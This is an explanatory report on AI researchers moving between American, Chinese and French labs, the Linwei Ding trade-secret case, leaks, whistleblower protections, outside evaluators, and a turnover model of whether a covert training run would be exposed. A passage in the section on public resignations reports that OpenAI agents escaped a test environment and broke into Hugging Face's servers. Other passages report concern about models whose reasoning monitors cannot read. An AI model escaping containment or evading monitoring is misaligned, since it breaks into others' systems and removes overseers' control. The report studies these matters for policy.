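Osawa and Victor report in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies* that Wu Yonghui had been at Google for 17 years and was one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini. ByteDance made him head of foundational research in Seed, its large-model team. TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) reports that several algorithm and technology leaders who had reported to Seed's existing head now reported to Wu. LabIndex's *Wu Yonghui (吴永辉)*, an unofficial directory entry, says that he manages about 1,500 people and makes the final technical decisions on Seedance, ByteDance's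 video-generation models.

DevX reported that Wu was to work from California, so he changed employers without changing countries. The move would not have needed a visa decision, and Californian law gave Google no non-compete to enforce. As a vice-president, he presumably knew which large bets on Gemini had succeeded by early 2025, but probably knew less about individual settings than the engineers who chose them. ByteDance hasn't said which of its methods, if any, draw on Google's work, and Google is not known to have accused him of taking anything.

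Some of the knowledge has since returned to American companies. Qiao followed Wu from Google to ByteDance in early 2025 and went to Meta before the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance’s Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang had gone to Apple earlier in 2025. Both took with them inside knowledge of how a leading Chinese lab worked.

Yao's case is the best documented. According to Tech Buzz China's unofficial profile, *YAO Shunyu (姚顺雨)* (2026), he was at OpenAI from June 2024 to September 2025 and worked on Operator and Deep Research, two early agents that browse the web for users. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Tencent announced his appointment on December 17, 2025, and that he answers directly to its president. He also runs the departments that handle Tencent's language models and the computing systems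 that support them.

Yao Shunyu led a complete rebuild of Tencent's pretraining and reinforcement learning software from February 2026, according to LabIndex's *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)*. His team then produced a model, Hy3 preview, in under three months. South China Morning Post's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm* (2026) describes it as fairly small, with 295 billion parameters at a time when many new models had trillions. OODA Loop's *Tencent unveils first flagship AI model with former OpenAI researcher at helm* relays that it was Tencent's most powerful model yet and on a par with the best Chinese models, but still trailed those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

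Hiring Yao seems to have produced results quickly, but it is unclear how much of them came from knowledge he gained at OpenAI. His known work there was on agents, so he probably had little first-hand experience of its pretraining, and pretraining was half of what his new team rebuilt. He was also already known for his published research. In 2022, before joining OpenAI, he created ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions, and anyone can use it.

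Dowson Tong, a senior Tencent executive, described Yao's contribution in terms of management, saying he had done a lot to simplify things at the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*. Meta's recruits may have helped in a similar way, by arriving with the authority to change how the lab worked.

Yao's move also made it easier for people who knew him to join Tencent. Tian, who has a doctorate from MIT, had worked at DeepMind and then with Yao at OpenAI. About a month after Tian's arrival, Cheng reported in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change* that Tian would take over multimodal work from Han Hu, who had reportedly resigned. Hu had come from Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China.

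### Mistral's founders

The three founders of Mistral AI, France's leading AI company, had also all worked in Paris for American-owned labs before they started the company in the spring of 2023. Arthur Mensch, who had co-written the Chinchilla paper, came from DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta's Llama team. None of them had to move to another country to bring this experience to a French company.

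Investors gave the company €105 million within weeks. It released Mistral 7B that September, about five months after it started, and in the company's own tests the model beat a version of Llama 2 nearly twice its size. This is stronger evidence that staff took know-how with them than anything public about Tencent or ByteDance, because largely the same people built a similar kind of model twice within a year. Meta and DeepMind had published much of what the founders knew, but few other start-ups with access to the same papers built a comparable model so quickly, which suggests that the founders' experience helped a lot.

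### The theft of files from Google

The moves described so far were lawful as far as anyone knows, but Linwei Ding was found guilty of economic espionage. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began copying confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022. By April 2023 he had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

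While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In a document he circulated in November 2023, he said the company had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it appear that he was at the office. He also applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

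Prosecutors charged Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20 because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

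On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge said the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay Google back nearly $190,000. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

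Ding took a lot of material, but there is no public sign that it helped anyone train a strong model. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But the plans for Google's chips were of limited use to Zhisuan because it couldn't have such chips made, and it also needed money and engineers. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, which MiraclePlus denies.

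### Visas and travel limits

The United States mostly controls who comes in. A 2020 proclamation by President Trump, which President Biden kept, denies visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that help China's military acquire technology. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but Trump said within weeks that they were still welcome. That September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers of any nationality. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers.

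Screening people at entry is a poor way to prevent what Ding did. He arrived in 2010 to study for a master's degree, 12 years before he copied anything, and became a permanent resident in 2021. Screening also turns away many people for each one who would have taken know-how home. If the US had refused entry to 100 researchers like those in Carnegie's sample, it would have kept ten of them from taking American experience to China, but American institutions would have lost the 87 who stayed, some of whom would presumably be working for Chinese labs instead.

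Once a researcher is in the United States, the government has few ways other than a criminal case to stop them from moving to a foreign lab. Since October 2022, export rules have required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before they help Chinese factories make advanced chips, but the rules don't cover work on language models.

Prosecutions can also drive away people who have done nothing wrong. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, whose cases against academics of Chinese origin mostly failed, according to The Wire China. The Biden administration ended it in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment cites studies that found a sharp rise over the past five years in researchers of Chinese origin leaving the United States, across many disciplines. It links the rise to general US-China tension, so the share due to prosecutions is unknown.

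China's reported limits apply to people leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets there. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's owner was holding passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affect. A researcher without a passport can't easily take a job in California, so the limits would restrict those people's job moves more than any American or British employment contract. They can't restrict someone like Wu, who already works abroad.

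### How much the returners explain

Engineers who moved from American chip firms to Korean and Taiwanese ones kept building on their old employers' inventions, which gives some support to the view that returning staff speed up other countries' progress. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece, argues that returners from American universities and from Microsoft's laboratory in China brought the "tacit art of doing research". DeepSeek's record gives this some support, since only ten of the 31 people credited on all seven papers have spent their whole careers in China, a smaller share than among its authors as a whole.

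That gap may be partly an artefact, because OpenAlex has more chances to attach another person's institution to someone with many publications. The same problem affects the finding that authors with American ties are the most cited, since an engineer mistaken for a senior American professor also gets the professor's citations.

China's commerce ministry, by contrast, attributed the country's progress in AI to long-term investment in basic research and to independent innovation combined with open cooperation. It did so after the sanctions over Ding's company, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. DeepSeek's record mostly supports this, though the ministry has an obvious interest in saying it. DeepSeek's team, trained largely in China, matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, using methods it had already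 begun to publish.

Tencent's experience supports this too. If Yao had brought OpenAI's lead with him, Hy3 preview should have overtaken models from Chinese rivals that had made no such hire, but it only matched them. One model made within five months of his appointment is a weak test, and later ones may do better. So far, he seems to have helped Tencent catch up with its Chinese rivals more than with OpenAI.

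Home-trained staff and published research probably explain most of China's progress, and returners mainly help rich companies that had fallen behind. A country with fewer experienced model builders depends much more on a handful of people, as France did on Mistral's founders. Even in France, home training and foreign labs both played a part, since the three founders trained there and gained their experience in the French offices of foreign labs.

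Foreign companies may rely more on hiring as American labs publish less. DeepSeek's engineers could read about the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio in published papers. If one lab keeps the next advance as important as these to itself, a foreign company will have to rediscover it, infer it from the lab's models, or hire someone from that lab.

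## What departing staff tell the press and outside experts

Rivals and foreign labs recruit researchers for their know-how, while reporters and outside safety experts mostly want facts about training runs. Former employees rarely supply those facts. Of ten prominent disclosures about how labs trained their models, only one came from a former employee who gave his name. Most came from people the public can't identify, and six of the ten concerned models that the lab had not released.

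### Ten disclosures

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and design, but much of this leaked within months of the release. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, divided among 16 "experts", and used only two of them for any given piece of text. By its account, OpenAI had trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, using some 25,000 Nvidia chips for about three months. SemiAnalysis didn't name its sources, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figures.

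Other disclosures described how projects were going. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI employees who had tested a model codenamed Orion found it a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 three months later. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify releasing it. In September 2026 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October.

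The one named source was Suchir Balaji, who had helped collect web data for GPT-4 and left OpenAI in August 2024. Two months later he told The New York Times that he believed the company had broken copyright law by training on such data. OpenAI said the law allowed such training.

In April 2025 a second person, posting anonymously on a Chinese-language forum, said he had resigned from Meta over its training of Llama 4. He alleged that the company had trained the model on questions from the tests used to score it. Meta denied this, and readers couldn't check whether he had ever worked there.

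| Model or team | What came out | Kind | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Size, design, amount of data, chips | Know-how and facts | July 2023, about 11 months after training ended | Unknown |
| Arrakis (OpenAI) | OpenAI had abandoned it | Facts | October 2023, some months later | Unknown |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Use of copyrighted web pages | Facts | October 2024, over two years after the data collection began | Named former employee |
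| Orion (OpenAI) | Smaller improvement than expected | Facts | November 2024, three months before release | Unnamed current employees |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Alleged training on test questions | Facts, which Meta denies | April 2025, days after release | Anonymous, claimed to have resigned |
| Behemoth (Meta) | Too little improvement, release delayed | Facts | May 2025, during development | Unknown |
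| Spud (OpenAI) | Initial development finished | Facts | March 2026, about a month before release | Unknown; Altman had told staff in a memo |
| Shazeer's team (Google) | Google had cut its computing power | Facts | 2026, probably within months | Unknown; Shazeer had told the team in a note |
| Astra (OpenAI) | A new technique that leaves less of the model's reasoning visible | A hint of know-how | September 1, 2026, two days before release began | Unknown |
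| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Release shelved | Facts | September 2026, before the planned release | Unknown |

Only the reports on GPT-4 and Astra contain any know-how. The GPT-4 figures revealed to competitors which design OpenAI had chosen, but the model was almost a year old by then, and they would still have had to work out the settings and data recipe themselves.

The timing of leaks about unreleased models suggests that current employees are the main source. Suppose 200 people know about an unreleased model and staff leave at a rate of 20% a year. After three months, about 10 of them will have left. Even if each of those 10 were five times as likely to talk to a reporter as each of the 190 who stayed, they would account for only about one leak in five.

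That argument rests on numbers, because the reports seldom show who talked. In seven of the ten cases, the source might be an employee, someone who had recently left, an investor or a supplier. The company can also pass on a story that suits it. Altman's memo and Shazeer's note each reached many people at once, and Mint does not say how the note got out. In some cases, information may get out without an employee talking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging meeting rooms at OpenAI.

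Anonymous sources also make errors harder to trace. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. Altman called the report fake news, and the model came out the following February, so the report had the date wrong, although Orion did exist. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's story about Astra "confused", but in the same post he worried about a race to build models that people can't monitor. Readers could reasonably conclude that part of the story was true, but they couldn't tell which part.

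Seven of the ten disclosures concern OpenAI and none concerns Anthropic. OpenAI loses a larger share of its staff, but it also gets more attention from reporters, and Anthropic has long limited knowledge of its training methods to a small group. The list can't show how much each of these factors contributes. It also can't show what share of training runs leak, because nobody can count the runs that stayed secret.

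### Resigning in public

People who resign in protest often attract more attention than leaks, but they seldom say much about training. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left within hours of each other. Fortune (2024) described their exits as part of a series that included Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The second complaint, like Shazeer's note, contains information about how a lab divided its chips, but Leike put his name to it.

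Most other departing staff offered judgements. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very capable AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish and that outsiders often dismiss warnings from people inside the industry as hype. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AI with general human abilities and not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks.

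When the economist Tom Cunningham resigned from OpenAI, he wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that his team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. WIRED obtained the message, according to Windows Central. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in a memo that also became public. Neither document was about how OpenAI trained a model.

People who warn about the future need to give their names if they want the public to trust their judgement, but they don't need to include technical details. Revealing a model's size does mean sharing such details, which is safer to do anonymously. Many of those who resign in protest also worked on safety or policy, so they know more about how a model behaves in tests than about how the lab built it.

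Public warnings are hard to check because they concern things that have not happened. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathised with the people who give them, but found the argument a little tedious at a time when the harms from chatbots had been more funny than frightening. Then, in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in late August. Days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that some AI researchers saw a real chance that their products would wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Coxon's warning had a large effect even though it revealed no secrets, since the evidence came from METR's published report.

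### What holds leavers back

Using a former employer's know-how in a new job pays well and seldom leads to a lawsuit. A researcher who tells a reporter the size of a training run risks being sued and gains nothing, so departing staff have little reason to share such details with the press unless they care strongly about the public knowing.

Departing staff may have to give up money to remain free to speak, as at OpenAI until 2024. The company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up shares he estimated at about 85% of his family's wealth.

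Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in the news site Vox in May 2024. Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take those shares back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their earned shares. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

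The withdrawal freed former staff to give opinions but not to reveal secrets, because they were still bound by confidentiality. In a June 2024 letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, called for a safe way to raise concerns about dangers. They asked companies not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed, but accepted that trade secrets should stay protected. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, covers the letter and the aftermath of the exit agreements.

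Even without any such clause, owning shares can keep former staff quiet. Those who leave a private company depend on it to arrange sales, so they have reason to stay on good terms with it. A stock-market listing weakens this incentive, because a former Anthropic employee can sell to anyone once the restrictions on early sales end.

Reputation also matters because the field has only a few major employers, and a lab is unlikely to hire someone it suspects of leaking, even without proof. This matters less to people who can earn a living elsewhere. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he soon founded an investment fund that grew to more than a billion dollars.

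### What the law protects

In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026 it has protected some employees of companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies may not punish those employees for certain reports or use contracts to prevent such reports.

The protection depends on who is reporting, what they report and to whom:

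- The person must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law's own rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.
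- They must tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

An employee who sues has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for other reasons. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

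The list of recipients does not include the press or nonprofits such as METR. The law also leaves out most people who know a training run well. An engineer who keeps the cluster running isn't normally responsible for assessing safety incidents, and the law's new protections don't cover contractors. An older California law partly fills the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a manager. The federal trade secrets law also protects someone who gives a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation.

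The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers former workers and protects those who go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or if the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. A former engineer at Mistral therefore has some legal protection for talking to a newspaper, while a former engineer at OpenAI has very little.

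### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had been looking for the source of The Information's story about Astra, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Investigators suspected the story came through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR had hired him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.

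OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in public. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It added that heated debates about safety happen every day at the company and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not published the details, saying that it normally keeps such matters private and that a public argument would settle nothing.

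The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it. The proposal was that labs should not build models whose reasoning people can't read.

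OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem. Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired the three because they had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor what models think. Balesni was less sure, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly hoping it was only a bad investigation by tired and paranoid people.

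Greenblatt denies being the source of the story. The public can't tell which account is true, because OpenAI holds the evidence and the disappearing messages are gone. Those messages could have hidden a leak, but many people in Silicon Valley use them, and Korbak calls them a basic security practice there. The evidence for retaliation is the timing and the lack of written reasons, which would also fit a clumsy search for a real leak.

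The three wrote to the safety committee of OpenAI's board that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible whichever account is true, because an employee who sees a colleague lose his job over contact with an outside evaluator will be more careful about talking to one. SB 53 may not help much. It does not cover the conversations the three had with METR and Greenblatt, and it would cover their internal warnings only if those warnings described a danger serious enough to meet the law's definition, or a breach of the law itself.

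The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* covered a similar, earlier case at OpenAI, the 2024 dismissal of Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI told him that it fired him, instead of giving him a warning, because of a memo he had sent to its board about weak security.

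### What outside evaluators may learn

Facts about a training run can leave a lab lawfully through outside evaluators. On October 15, two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them in public.

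Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architectures remain off limits. Anthropic said architectures have a high risk of leaking. The exclusion protects the company's know-how, but METR can still learn many facts about a run.

But the exclusion may also hide a risk. A model's design partly determines how much of its reasoning it writes down, which is what concerned the researchers at OpenAI. An evaluator can test whether the written reasoning matches what the model does, but may miss a problem that the design would make obvious. A person familiar with the labs told Reuters that companies often treat the information evaluators need to judge the risks as intellectual property.

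OpenAI gave outsiders less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including versions of the model saved during training. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not.

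Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with strict rules on talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

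These terms protect OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but they also discourage employees from telling an evaluator things the company would rather hide. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that an investigation is not independent if the company decides much of what it covers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the programme but noted that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

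METR has proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. Its work can reach the public quickly even without such a general rule. On November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced the access deal, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR says the report alarmed people in the field, and some called for new regulation.

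## Whether staff turnover would expose a secret training run

Outside evaluators such as METR can work only where a lab lets them in, and a company or government that trained a large model in breach of an international agreement would keep them out. A training run hidden from the public or the agreement's inspectors could still be exposed if someone who knew about it talked. The chance of that depends on how many people know, how fast they leave, and how willing each of them is to talk.

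### A simple model

If N people know about the run and leave at a yearly rate λ, then N(1 − e^(−λT)) of them will have left after T years. With 200 people and a two-year project, 66 would leave at OpenAI's rate of 0.20 and about 40 at Anthropic's rate of 0.11.

Someone who left in the second month has had nearly two years to talk, while someone who left last week has had a few days. Exposure is therefore measured in person-years, where one person-year is one person holding the knowledge for one year. Integrating the number of leavers over the project gives N(T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ) person-years outside the lab, which is 70 at OpenAI's rate and 41 at Anthropic's.

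If each departed employee has a chance q of disclosing the run in any year, the expected number of disclosures is q times the person-years, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−q × person-years). For OpenAI's 70 person-years, if q is 1%, the expected number is 0.7 and the chance of exposure is 50%. If q is 0.1%, the chance is 7%.

Staff who stay can talk too. The team of 200 has 400 person-years of knowledge, and if people left at OpenAI's rate, 330 of those would remain inside the project. Staff who stay have a job to lose and are easier to watch, so in the right half of the table they are assumed to be a tenth as likely to talk as leavers.

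| Leaver's yearly chance of disclosing | Leavers only, λ = 0.11 | Leavers only, λ = 0.20 | With stayers, λ = 0.11 | With stayers, λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1% |

Moving from Anthropic's departure rate to OpenAI's raises the chance of exposure from 54% to 64% in the top row. Making everyone ten times more discreet cuts that chance from 64% to 10%. Even if nobody left, 400 person-years inside, with a 0.1% chance of disclosure in each, would give a 33% chance of exposure. The measured departure rates differ by less than a factor of three, from 0.08 for DeepSeek's V3 team to 0.22 for Meta, whereas plausible values of q differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

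Leavers also tend to talk late. Only 19 of the 70 person-years they spend outside fall in the first year, and a six-month project would produce five. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warnings before a country has gained a meaningful advantage from cheating. Former staff would often talk too late for that, though they could still help prove afterwards that the run took place.

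The model leaves out replacement hiring. If the project replaces everyone who leaves, it has 80 leavers instead of 66, and the chance in the top right cell rises from 64% to 70%. The model also leaves out colleagues' influence on each other. If people mostly talk or keep quiet as a group, the same average q gives a lower chance that anyone talks.

A team of 200 may also be an underestimate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors named in developers' reports and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Such lists omit many data-centre workers and suppliers. With 1,254 people, OpenAI's departure rate and a q of only 0.1%, the chance of exposure from leavers alone would be 36%.

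### How likely people are to talk

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to measure q. To judge whether very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret, Grimes estimated the chance of a leak from three that had been exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least half by the time the secret came out.

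The lowest estimated rate of exposure, from PRISM, is about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a covert run that 200 people knew about for two years would have a 0.16% chance of exposure, or about one in 600. The rate from the FBI case is 60 times higher, which would make the chance 9%.

Grimes deliberately chose low values to show that even very discreet conspirators could not hide a plot involving hundreds of thousands of people. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 employees of the agency as people who knew. Robbins (2017) objected in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew about PRISM, Grimes's method gives a q of 0.04%, and the covert run has a 15% chance of exposure. If 30 knew, the chance is 81%, so the estimate depends heavily on how many people are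 assumed to have known.

There is also an error in the other direction, because all three of Grimes's secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) makes this a central objection. Grimes admits the possible bias but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been part of the conspiracy. Edward Snowden, for example, came across the surveillance programmes as a contractor. For a covert run, N should therefore include people who might stumble on it, such as a network technician who notices that a cluster is busier than its records show.

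Having the information does not always lead to exposure, either. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for years before Peter Buxtun, a health official, took his concerns to the press. Hagen adds that a secret kept long enough to serve its purpose has succeeded, even if it comes out later.

Grimes's equations also contain a mistake. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of Grimes's curves show the chance that a conspiracy has already been exposed falling as conspirators die, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the correction, which doesn't affect his results for groups of constant size. Adding up person-years avoids the problem because the risk from past years stays in the total.

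Leaks from the AI labs themselves may be a better guide. Five of the leaks described earlier were about unreleased OpenAI models, and they appeared over about three years. If 1,000 people knew about such models at any one time, there was one leak for every 600 person-years, or a q of 0.17%. If only 200 knew, q was 0.8%. A covert team of 200 that leaked at these rates would have a 49% to 96% chance of exposure over two years.

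This estimate is rough, since it counts only prominent leaks, and some of the sources may not have been employees. People would also behave differently on a covert run, because they would have a much stronger moral reason to speak but might risk prison instead of dismissal.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the obvious comparison, because the US government kept a very large technical project secret while people constantly left it. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found staff figures in a once-secret report. The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944, but it hired about 610,000 in total by the end of 1946, and more than 560,000 left.

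Turnover on the Manhattan Project was far higher than at any AI lab. On average, 20% of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, left every month. Among the workers who ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, 6.6% left every month, about four times OpenAI's rate, and a little over 40% of those who left had been fired. Wellerstein estimates that 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Since the project never employed more than 125,310 at once, at least about 360,000 must have left before the public learned what they had been building.

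Very few Manhattan Project workers could have given the secret away. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, the vast majority didn't know what the project was for. When Bill Wilcox, who later worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be doing, he was told only that it was secret. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most, so perhaps a hundredth of the workforce knew enough to reveal the secret.

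However, the project's declassified official history records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most seem to have been careless talk. If the cases fell within about two years and the workforce averaged 100,000, the rate was roughly 0.75% per person per year, close to the top row of the table above.

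Most of these leaks revealed only fragments, and fragments are hard to recognise. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed security staff by preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed a story about a mysterious closed town in New Mexico. The wartime director of censorship still called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Wellerstein, however, thinks that work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

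The Soviet government learned much more about the Manhattan Project than newspaper readers did, because Soviet agents and sympathisers had penetrated it. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page from 1944 in which officials nonetheless claimed that they had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies. The project's security force tapped phones and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos, and for about five years nobody outside knew the spies had been there (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*).

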